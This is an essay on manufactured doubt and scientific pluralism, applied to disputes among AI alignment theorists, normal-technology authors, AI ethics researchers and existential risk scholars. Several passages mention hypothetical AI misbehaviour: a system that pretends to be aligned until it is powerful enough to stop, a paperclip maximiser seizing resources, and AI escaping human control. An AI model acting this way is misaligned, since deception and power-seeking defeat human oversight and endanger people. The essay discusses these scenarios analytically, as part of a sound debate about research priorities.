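By the early 1950s epidemiologists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, quotes a tobacco executive's description of the industry's response: "Doubt is our product." The executive called doubt the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Such manufactured doubt is disagreement produced to delay action rather than to learn something. Oil companies later used it against climate science. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found some of the same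 people in both campaigns. The physicist Frederick Seitz directed a research program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and later attacked the 1995 report of the United Nations climate panel.

Some doubts about the link between smoking and cancer were legitimate rather than manufactured. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that some hidden factor, perhaps genetic, might make people both smoke and get cancer. Fisher was a smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his objection was good. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered it in 1959 with a short calculation.

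Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden factor causes the extra cancers. Let a fraction p₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction p₀ of nonsmokers have the factor, and let the risk of cancer be a with it and b without it. The ratio of smokers' risk to nonsmokers' risk is then

[p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] / [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b].

This ratio is largest when b is zero, and then it equals p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so the factor had to be at least nine times as common among them. If 10% of nonsmokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would have to have it, and nobody knew of any such factor.

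Fisher's objection led to a method statisticians still use to judge how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a correlation. Tobacco companies went on calling the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven for decades. The doubt was useful until it was answered, and became a delaying tactic when people kept repeating it as if nobody had replied.

### Criteria for harmful dissent

Weinel wants to help policymakers recognize controversies they can ignore. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and telling the press. A government that investigated every claim like this would soon run out of money. He proposes asking whether the claim tries to fit with existing science where it can, whether the person making it has relevant expertise, whether anyone has done research to support it, and whether experts are still arguing about it.

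Ignoring such questions can lead to deaths. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, publicly questioned the safety of AZT, a drug that reduces the chance that a mother with HIV will infect her baby. The government estimated that about 70,000 babies were infected each year, and trials suggested that a drug program could halve that number. A year's delay therefore meant roughly 35,000 avoidable infections.

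Agent foundations and the normal-technology view both do fairly well on Weinel's first three questions, while the two-page proof that no program can deceive its user does badly. The last question is harder to answer because someone has to decide which experts count. Many machine learning researchers ignore agent foundations, and many alignment researchers ignore the normal-technology view, so either could look like a closed question to a policymaker who consulted only the researchers who ignore it.

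The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a different set of criteria in 2015, with climate skepticism in mind. They hold that dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry when all of these conditions are met:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenters try to avoid risks to producers, such as needless regulation, at the expense of risks to the public.
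4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Dissent of this kind harms science as well as policy. Climate scientists have had to spend time answering poor objections and personal attacks, and some may have stated their conclusions more timidly as a result.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that such conditions are hard to apply. Scientists often disagree about what the standards are and whether a study has violated them. People also disagree about how to weigh risks to producers against risks to the public, so those who apply a test that relies on this weighing may condemn dissenters for having different values. De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry that campaigns against bad dissent will discourage good dissent too, and they think many disputes that look scientific are really about policy.

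Disputes about AI make their case stronger. Suppose a dissenter denies that advanced AI could escape human control. If the denial is wrong, the consequences are severe, and it suits companies that want less regulation. But there are no established standards for forecasting the behavior of machines that don't exist yet, so nobody can say whether the dissenter has violated any. It is also unclear who the producers are. Strict licensing would burden AI companies in general, but it might help the largest ones by keeping out smaller competitors. An opponent of licensing could then use the same conditions to accuse its supporters of serving industry.

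Shaw answers on Feyerabend's behalf that cranks have no place in the debate, but that if a view has supporters, the public should look for someone who defends it without being a crank and hear them out. Feyerabend didn't say what should happen if nobody like that can be found. Shaw also sees a difficulty with industry money, because when a company secretly shapes a study or writes the paper itself, critics can't see the steps they would want to challenge, so adding more voices doesn't help much. Brown adds that Feyerabend meant his proposals for citizens who had learned to handle conflicting views, and expected them to learn this gradually by taking part in real decisions.

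Fisher is a good example of the person Shaw would look for. Governments could have heard him out and still put warnings on cigarettes while he kept looking for the hidden factor. Delay did the harm, and a government can avoid it without silencing anyone. Shaw's answer is therefore easier to accept for research than for policy, where somebody still has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

### What remembered cases leave out

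When Arrhenius told his professor, Per Cleve, that he had a new theory, Cleve said it was very interesting and then said "Good-bye." He later explained that new theories appear constantly and almost all soon vanish, so he had assumed this one would too. That was a sensible statistical judgment. Chang's readers hear about the exchange only because Arrhenius turned out to be right, since nobody tells stories about the students Cleve was right to send away.

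Suppose experts dismiss 200 theories, of which four are correct, and historians later write about three of the correct ones and two of the others. Their readers would see a success rate of 60%, although only 2% of the dismissed theories were correct. Stories about manufactured doubt have the opposite bias, because people remember the doubters who were wrong and did harm.

Historians also disagree about what the remembered cases show. *Pluralism in Historiography* points out that philosophers have interpreted Lavoisier's victory over the phlogiston theory in pluralist, rationalist, structural-realist and sociological ways. Chang thinks chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. But several phlogiston theorists had already identified phlogiston with hydrogen, so it isn't obvious what chemists lost when they dropped the name.

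Historical cases can still show that something is possible and how it happened. Electrolysis researchers made progress without an agreed theory, and tobacco companies exploited scientists' willingness to keep questions open. To estimate how often dismissed ideas succeed, a funder would have to check, decades later, what became of every proposal it received in a given year, including those it rejected.

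### Accusing opponents of serving industry

Some critics say warnings about superintelligence advertise AI companies' products, while others say calling AI a normal technology helps those companies avoid regulation. Almost any conclusion about AI suits some company, so a convenient conclusion is weak evidence of bad faith. The case against the tobacco industry was much stronger because lawsuits uncovered internal documents in which executives described what they were doing.

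Industry funding doesn't reliably distinguish useful dissent from harmful doubt either. Fisher took industry money and raised an objection that deserved an answer. The program Seitz directed for R. J. Reynolds helped pay for Stanley Prusiner's research, which later won a Nobel Prize, on prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. The company may well have wanted a distraction from cigarettes, but the discovery was real. Doubt can also do harm when no company profits from it, as the delay over AZT showed.

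A critic who suspects manufactured doubt in AI can ask whether the funder had a say in what the researchers published, whether the researchers have ever reported a result their funder would dislike, and whether they changed their objection when somebody answered it or simply repeated it. These questions are more useful than asking about motive. An alignment researcher who works at an AI company and a normal-technology author with a company grant should both be able to answer them.

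## What the camps have written about one another

Anyone who uses the pluralist defense owes rivals the same patience. To find out who has broken that obligation, a reader can check what the camps have published about each other for authors who ask rivals for something, such as tests, numbers or a worked-out mechanism, that their own side doesn't supply. Most of the best-known defenders of theoretical alignment research don't use the pluralist defense at all.

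### Theorists who think most of their field is looking in the wrong place

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks they pick problems they can make progress on rather than the problems that will decide whether humanity survives.

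Wentworth explains how this happens with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some modest results and feels he is making progress. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily tell whether they matter, so he stays in the field. Wentworth concedes that, on this model, the easy problems could still be the right ones. He thinks they aren't, but doesn't argue for that here because he says the full argument would take hundreds of pages. He links to earlier posts and tells researchers who feel insulted to have the debate there.

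Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and keep them mostly separate from the existing field. In Zollman's simulations, loosely connected groups are slower to give up on an idea, which suggests a pluralist reason for the separation. Wentworth instead defends it directly, on the grounds that the existing field rewards the wrong work.

He doesn't apply his standard evenly. He faults most researchers for getting no closer to solving the hard problems, but he credits physicists with seeing "footholds" and says many theorists at a recent conference were making progress, without explaining how an outsider could check. His model of Alice and Bob also fits theorists. Someone who proves one theorem after another about FairBot has visible results and feels she is making progress, so she will probably stay in the field whether or not FairBot resembles any AI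 system people will build.

Reviewers on the forum LessWrong later disagreed about the post. One gave it −4 points, said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to solvable problems, and read most of the post as a complaint about other researchers' taste. Another gave it +4 but objected to treating alignment as a field for solving one given problem. This reviewer thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, which is closer to a pluralist defense than anything Wentworth wrote.

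Others who worry about advanced AI make the opposite complaint about theorists. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes the theoretical work of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as an attempt to solve the problem with "galaxy-brained math proofs". It questions this approach because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, so progress in aligning these systems probably will too.

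In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares judges other people's plans by whether they address what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to work in many new areas while whatever kept it aligned stops working. He considers a plan to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system pursuing any chosen goal, even making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond.

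He calls the people he criticizes commendable, warns that his imaginary dialogues may misrepresent them, and admits that he isn't giving full arguments. He thinks Wentworth is probably wrong, but welcomes his research on how minds form concepts because it would help with the hard problem if it succeeded. He thinks that solving the sharp left turn is necessary but not sufficient, and he endorses work on other real problems. He doesn't want everyone to work on the sharp left turn, but he complains that hardly anyone does.

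He asks rivals for a mechanism that would survive the sharp left turn. His own evidence that this turn will happen is largely an analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced humans who invented birth control. Researchers whose plans he rejects can fairly answer that his account of the difficulty is as vague as he finds their solutions. He does invite people who doubt the problem is real to tell him why.

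Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go. By this analogy, they don't need to describe in detail how the catastrophe would happen. Critics such as the philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities and that the book does too little to show one is coming.

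Yudkowsky and Soares hold AI companies to a much higher standard in the book. They compare today's alignment work to alchemy and want a mature science before anyone builds superintelligence. The difference may be fair, since people who build something dangerous should arguably have to prove more than people who ask them to stop. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international treaty that limits who may gather large numbers of advanced chips and bans the publication of research on more efficient AI methods. Because they would use their theory to make policy and stop other people's research, they can't also ask for the tolerance that Feyerabend and Mill recommended.

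The charge of inconsistency therefore does not apply to Wentworth, Soares and Yudkowsky, who never said that every research line deserves patience. Without that principle, though, their case is only as strong as their arguments about AI. If a funder gives Soares a fair hearing and decides that a sharp left turn is unlikely, Soares has no further claim on the money.

A commenter on Wentworth's post describes another problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, developed and promoted agent foundations. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed, although the commenter still thinks any serious attempt at alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations. Research that people support because its leaders believe in it will lose that support when the leaders stop believing. A pluralist defense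 would still have applied after MIRI gave up hope, because it doesn't depend on MIRI being right.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer objections point by point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They meant it only to state a worldview, and answering each objection would have made it several times longer. Wentworth made nearly the same excuse for his post.

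They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle it. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements of its path were imprecise, and better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war doesn't meet the definition, because an analyst who puts the chance of one in the next decade at 10% is mostly uncertain about how events will unfold, and more observation won't help much.

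Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their example is the old thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

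There is good reason to study a risk that is speculative in this sense, because research could settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a pluralist defense that extends to their opponents. They say that compromise is healthy in research funding, and they recommend joint projects by researchers who disagree. They also want more money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it.

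They are stricter about policy than about research. Some measures, such as requiring companies to be more transparent, would help whoever is right, but others would help in one future and do harm in the other. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might contain a superintelligence, but if AI is normal, it would concentrate economic power and leave many products with the same weaknesses. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that people with different values can accept, and to avoid restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This fits their leniency about research as long as they hold the policies they favor to the same standard.

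### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Its members, who include the writer Scott Alexander, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which includes a direct test of whether the two follow their own rule.

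Narayanan and Kapoor list harms they expect even from normal AI, including worse inequality and the erosion of social trust. The forecasters point out that nobody knows whether AI will damage social trust or improve it, so this risk is speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition. Nobody has a precise model of it either, though Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of AI catastrophe for lacking one. The objection is sound for social trust but weaker for inequality, because the Industrial Revolution gives some evidence of what a powerful new technology can do to workers.

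The forecasters also doubt that estimating the risk of nuclear war is so different from estimating the risk from AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. For both nuclear war and AI, people start from weak historical comparisons and adjust them by judgment. The forecasters grant that AI is the harder case but call this a difference of degree. They compare Narayanan and Kapoor to people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. They also warn against treating great uncertainty as proof of safety.

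The warning that nobody can be sure advanced AI is safe also applies to restrictions on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some restrictions would make catastrophe more likely. They decline to give probabilities themselves but say they are describing the "median outcome". That is also a claim about probability, and it depends on electricity and the internet being the right comparisons, which the forecasters dispute.

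The two sides disagree even about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. Their example is a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. They also cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but so rarely that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies.

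Narayanan and Kapoor later replied, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that such surveys mix trivial uses with serious ones. In the American Medical Association's survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures come from different questions, and neither measures how often doctors changed a treatment because of what a chatbot wrote. The camps could settle part of their disagreement by agreeing on what to measure.

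They also disagree about what limits AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because cars have to learn in a world where mistakes kill people. The forecasters reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think the slow progress of self-driving cars shows only that past AI systems needed far more examples than people do, and they see no reason why future systems should. The comparison with teenagers shows that AI systems could learn from fewer examples, but it doesn't show when they will.

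The last dispute is about preparing early. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have been futile to try to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so they don't try to describe what comes after the advanced but normal AI they expect. The forecasters guess that, on this view, the later stage is 50 to 100 years away. They argue that people should still start preparing now, as they wish earlier generations had done for climate change and antibiotic resistance. But bacteria were already becoming resistant when doctors could have prescribed fewer antibiotics, whereas someone preparing for a machine of the 2090s has to guess what it will be like. The forecasters accept that foresight gets worse with distance and claim only that it keeps some value.

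Each side also says the other has more support. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the superintelligence view dominates discussion of AI and that safety research neglects theirs. The AI Futures Project calls the second claim false. It says papers on topics like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also roughly estimates that 125 researchers work on catastrophic risk at all companies combined, and compares this with the more than 400 people Microsoft reported working on responsible AI in 2024.

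Both could be right, because one side is talking about public discussion and the other is counting papers and staff. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every conversation about AI safety in San Francisco centers on AI that rapidly improves itself. The amount of research on bias is also a poor measure of support for the work Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, on questions like how attackers use AI. The dispute matters because Feyerabend's argument protects whichever view is in the minority, which gives both camps a reason to call themselves the minority.

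### The normal-technology view after another year of progress

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, which predicts slow effects on society, not slow progress in the laboratory. They also said that mixing their view with its rival risks inconsistency, so if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it.

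Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is skeptical that superintelligence is close but thinks the forecasting record on capabilities favors the people who expect it. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams also notes that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

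The record on social effects is better for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a scenario for the years up to 2026. According to the guide, it was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, and Kokotajlo conceded the error. The economy has also behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, at least up to the spring of 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety but found that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that had seemed easy to automate were adding workers.

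In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. To limit harm from misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want governments to pay for security tests at hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

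These criteria partly answer a challenge from the AI Futures Project, which asked whether rules against AI discrimination also restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. A law against biased hiring systems addresses a harm that researchers have documented and burdens the companies responsible. But a law to protect social trust from future AI would have to meet the same high standard as a law against superintelligence.

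Their position on self-improving AI has moved. The thesis as restated in the 2025 guide was meant to hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside it, in regulation and how organizations work. Only a footnote added that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and gave self-improvement as an example. He told the audience to take the possibility seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it.

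Narayanan kept the view, developed it and named a condition under which it would fail, as Feyerabend's principle of tenacity permits. By that standard he is doing at least as well as Altair, who says that the agents he studies don't exist yet and hasn't said which AI system would count as one. Both men hold that progress in today's AI doesn't affect their central claims. But Narayanan and Kapoor can name facts that do affect theirs, such as how many hours people spend using AI and what it does to employment, and anyone can check those every year.

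The condition still lacks a numerical threshold. Without one, people can disagree about whether it has been met. Williams cites an assessment by the research organization METR, which found that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. Narayanan could call that more of the gradual automation he always expected, even if others saw the beginning of the discontinuity. He and Kapoor have said they want to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system with thresholds for each kind of work. If they published a threshold for AI research before anyone reached it, their opponents could hold them to it.

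One of their predictions has become harder to test. They originally wrote that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple software. Alexander replied that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In the guide, they explained that AI will often improve the human forecasters too. If a team that relies on an advanced AI system counts as human, AI may never beat it, however capable AI becomes. They could fix this by keeping the original comparison, in which the people use only simple software.

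They can be demanding about other people's evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues (2026) objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code or the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that AI agents can work on their own for very long periods. A respectable thinker, in Feyerabend's sense, would do the same with a result that was awkward for their own view.

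### AI ethics and its own forecasts

Researchers in AI ethics often object to writing about future AI at all. The philosopher Seth Lazar reports in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that some critics consider such writing wrong in itself, because it makes companies' irresponsible marketing more believable. Ethicists raised a similar complaint about work on nanotechnology in the 2000s. Lazar suspects that some scholars who study future AI try to prove their independence by making their forecasts apocalyptic.

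In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had warned about the dangers of large language models in a 2021 paper, replied that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary. They wanted regulators to concentrate on harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. That August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that much AI research from companies and the academics they fund was junk science that nobody could reproduce. They urged policymakers to rely on solid studies of actual harm.

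AI ethics research on present harms meets this empirical demand. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Anyone with a similar set of photographs could repeat the test.

Some of these authors also make claims about what AI will be unable to do, and these claims have fared much worse against the evidence. In 2020 Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistical patterns of English and begins to answer messages. When a woman at one end writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with only some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected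 words to things in the world. Language models now answer questions like this easily.

Bender can reply that the models still don't understand their answers and that the reader supplies the meaning. That is a respectable position in the philosophy of language, but if it is compatible with any answer a model might give, it no longer predicts what models will fail to do, so it can't be a reason to dismiss forecasts of their abilities. An AI ethics author who protects the theory this way has little standing to complain that alignment theorists protect theirs from experiments.

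The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is also causal and testable. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the conversation about AI in September 2026, and that the vocabulary of superintelligence misdirects public concern. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't measure what funders, journalists or legislators do, so Sinha could still be right about them. But the burden of proof is on the people who make the claim, as it is on alignment researchers who predict a catastrophe.

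Other criticisms of the risk camp don't depend on a forecast. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody can test a system for safety unless its designers have specified what it is for, so trying to build an AI that can do everything is unsafe engineering. An alignment researcher could accept that argument entirely. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, calls much writing about human-level AI "speculative non-fiction" that treats the technology as a philosopher's stone. This may be fair to some authors, but it doesn't help readers judge those who show their calculations.

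AI ethics and the normal-technology view are separate camps, although the AI Futures Project counted research on bias and fairness on Narayanan and Kapoor's side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the label "normal" altogether. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell is friendlier but points out that the case against drastic regulation doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. An AI ethics researcher can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about superintelligence and still want much tougher rules than they do.

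### Charges of bad motive

Critics of the risk camp often write about its members' motives. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) portrays technology leaders as prophets who insist that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. If Gebru and Torres are right, that would be a good reason to ask who benefits from the utopias that some of the camp's members describe, but it wouldn't show whether a system built in 2030 will obey its designers.

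The risk camp does this too, often to its own members. Wentworth tells a story about the head of an AI company who hears two safety experts. One says that alignment is very hard and that companies shouldn't race. The other's view leaves a little more room for racing, so the company adopts a convenient version of it. Wentworth also thinks individual researchers notice the hard problem, flinch, and then invent reasons for working on something else. He adds that anyone he argues out of one reason will promptly find another. This charge is very hard to answer, because a good reason for working on an easier problem looks exactly like a rationalization. One commenter in the LessWrong reviews dismissed his post as "armchair psychologizing".

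*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish the critic admits to sharing. That wish could explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

A self-interested warning can still be right. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) wrote in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the calls were perhaps self-serving but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. That month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who quits an AI company to say this is unlikely to be advertising its products, though resigning doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

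The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology," have mostly avoided such charges. The forecasters call Narayanan and Kapoor "honorable foils" and about 75% allies, since both groups want companies to report incidents and governments to protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor call Alexander's reply a good-faith effort that mostly talks past them. They expected to talk past him in return, so they offered moderated conversations instead of a point-by-point answer.

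## The 2023 call for pluralism in existential risk studies

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the AI risk camp from outside. In 2023, researchers in the neighboring field of existential risk studies asked their own community to make more room for its critics and for unfamiliar methods. Their main argument closely resembled the hedging defense of speculative alignment work, so the replies show how some members of that community responded when the same reasoning was used to support other views.

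### The techno-utopian approach

The academic field of existential risk studies investigates human extinction and comparable disasters, whether from AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a school they call the techno-utopian approach has dominated the field since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. They attribute three beliefs to this school. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of living beyond the human, such as digital minds, has value. Total utilitarianism holds that we should aim for the greatest total well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Strong longtermism holds that people should sometimes choose whatever is best for the far future, even at the expense of the present.

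These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be right, but think it risky for a whole field to rely on one.

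They also want different methods. Researchers in the field often take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Climate scientists also study how vulnerable people are and how one failure leads to another. For example, spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet may look safe on its own, but if a war destroyed the equipment, the warming that the spraying had masked would arrive quickly. A researcher who ranks hazards separately could miss this danger.

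Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars who do speculative research seek political influence and have gained it, since their ideas have reached a United Nations report and a British prime minister. This weakens any defense that relies on keeping research and policy apart, such as the claim that these scholars are only exploring ideas. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to consider the field's policy proposals before governments adopt them.

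Their pluralism gives less support to speculative work on AI. They think AI gets priority over climate change partly because so little is known about it, which makes it easier to construct scenarios in which everyone dies. They say a field that looks for a single hazard of that kind "will end up writing science fiction". They suggest a plausibility threshold to keep money and attention from going to highly improbable events, and elsewhere define "plausible" as consistent with background knowledge. Research on FairBot would easily pass that test, but the two-page proof about deception would fail it. However, they also want the field to set priorities by a replicable procedure based on evidence, under which agent foundations would do much worse.

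Cremer and Kemp examine their own remedy less critically. They argue that a more diverse field would make better predictions, citing a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group solves problems better than a group of individually stronger members. Everyone in that model is trying to maximize the same quantity, but that condition doesn't hold for the people Cremer and Kemp want to bring in, who disagree about which futures are good.

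### The statement's four reasons

*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard, 2022) said that the field was at a crossroads and had to decide how to define itself. In May 2023 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held a workshop on pluralism. Eighteen participants, including Maas and Beard, then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated and mostly wrote. The statement gives four reasons for wanting a greater variety of methods, assumptions and people.

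The 2023 call for pluralism appeals partly to uncertainty. It argues that evidence about many existential risks is so sparse that "no decisive case can be made for a single approach", and that researchers should hedge by starting from different assumptions. A defender of agent foundations could use almost the same words. Like other hedging arguments, it also applies to the normal-technology view if the funder's aim is broad enough.

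They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that nobody would have reached alone. Futerman later suggested that a community discussing AI alongside geoengineering would have considered a pause in AI development much earlier. Some evidence supports this. Cremer and Kemp asked in 2021 why the field so rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies, and by 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a treaty to stop AI development. Rapid progress in AI alone may have persuaded Yudkowsky and Soares, but Cremer and Kemp had raised the option when much of the field considered it infeasible.

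The third reason is political. Different risks may have the same political causes, and people can support the same measure for different reasons. This favors including AI ethics researchers, who may want the same rules for AI companies as people who fear extinction do. It gives no reason to include people who would make poor allies, however good their research is.

Finally, the signatories are unsure which ethical theory is right, and they think researchers who judge possible futures should consider several. This reasoning also supports AI ethics and Cremer and Kemp's objections to techno-utopian values, but not a fringe claim about how computers work.

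The signatories acknowledged that all this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities. They also wanted funding power to be "distributed among the community rather than allocated by a few actors and funders".

Before that request, Cremer had reported in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a 2021 post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (EA), that people had tried to stop her paper with Kemp, largely for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied that they wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone. Commenters then debated whether a funder can tell bad work from work it disagrees with. One thought that adding funders would help only up to a point, because funders who think alike amount to one funder, and funders who differ too much will pay for work that the others consider harmful. Another answered that even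 like-minded funders would make it less likely that a researcher loses all support by upsetting one person. Adding funders can therefore protect a critic whom one funder resents, but not a critic whose work they all judge to be bad.

### The demand for a list

Futerman posted the statement on the same forum in August 2023. In an archived copy of the discussion, the post has 29 points and the most popular objection, by a commenter called quinn, has 59. Quinn wanted "whitelists and blacklists" to separate the underrepresented views that deserved another look from those that should stay underrepresented. Quinn thought that without these lists, the statement was mainly inviting applause.

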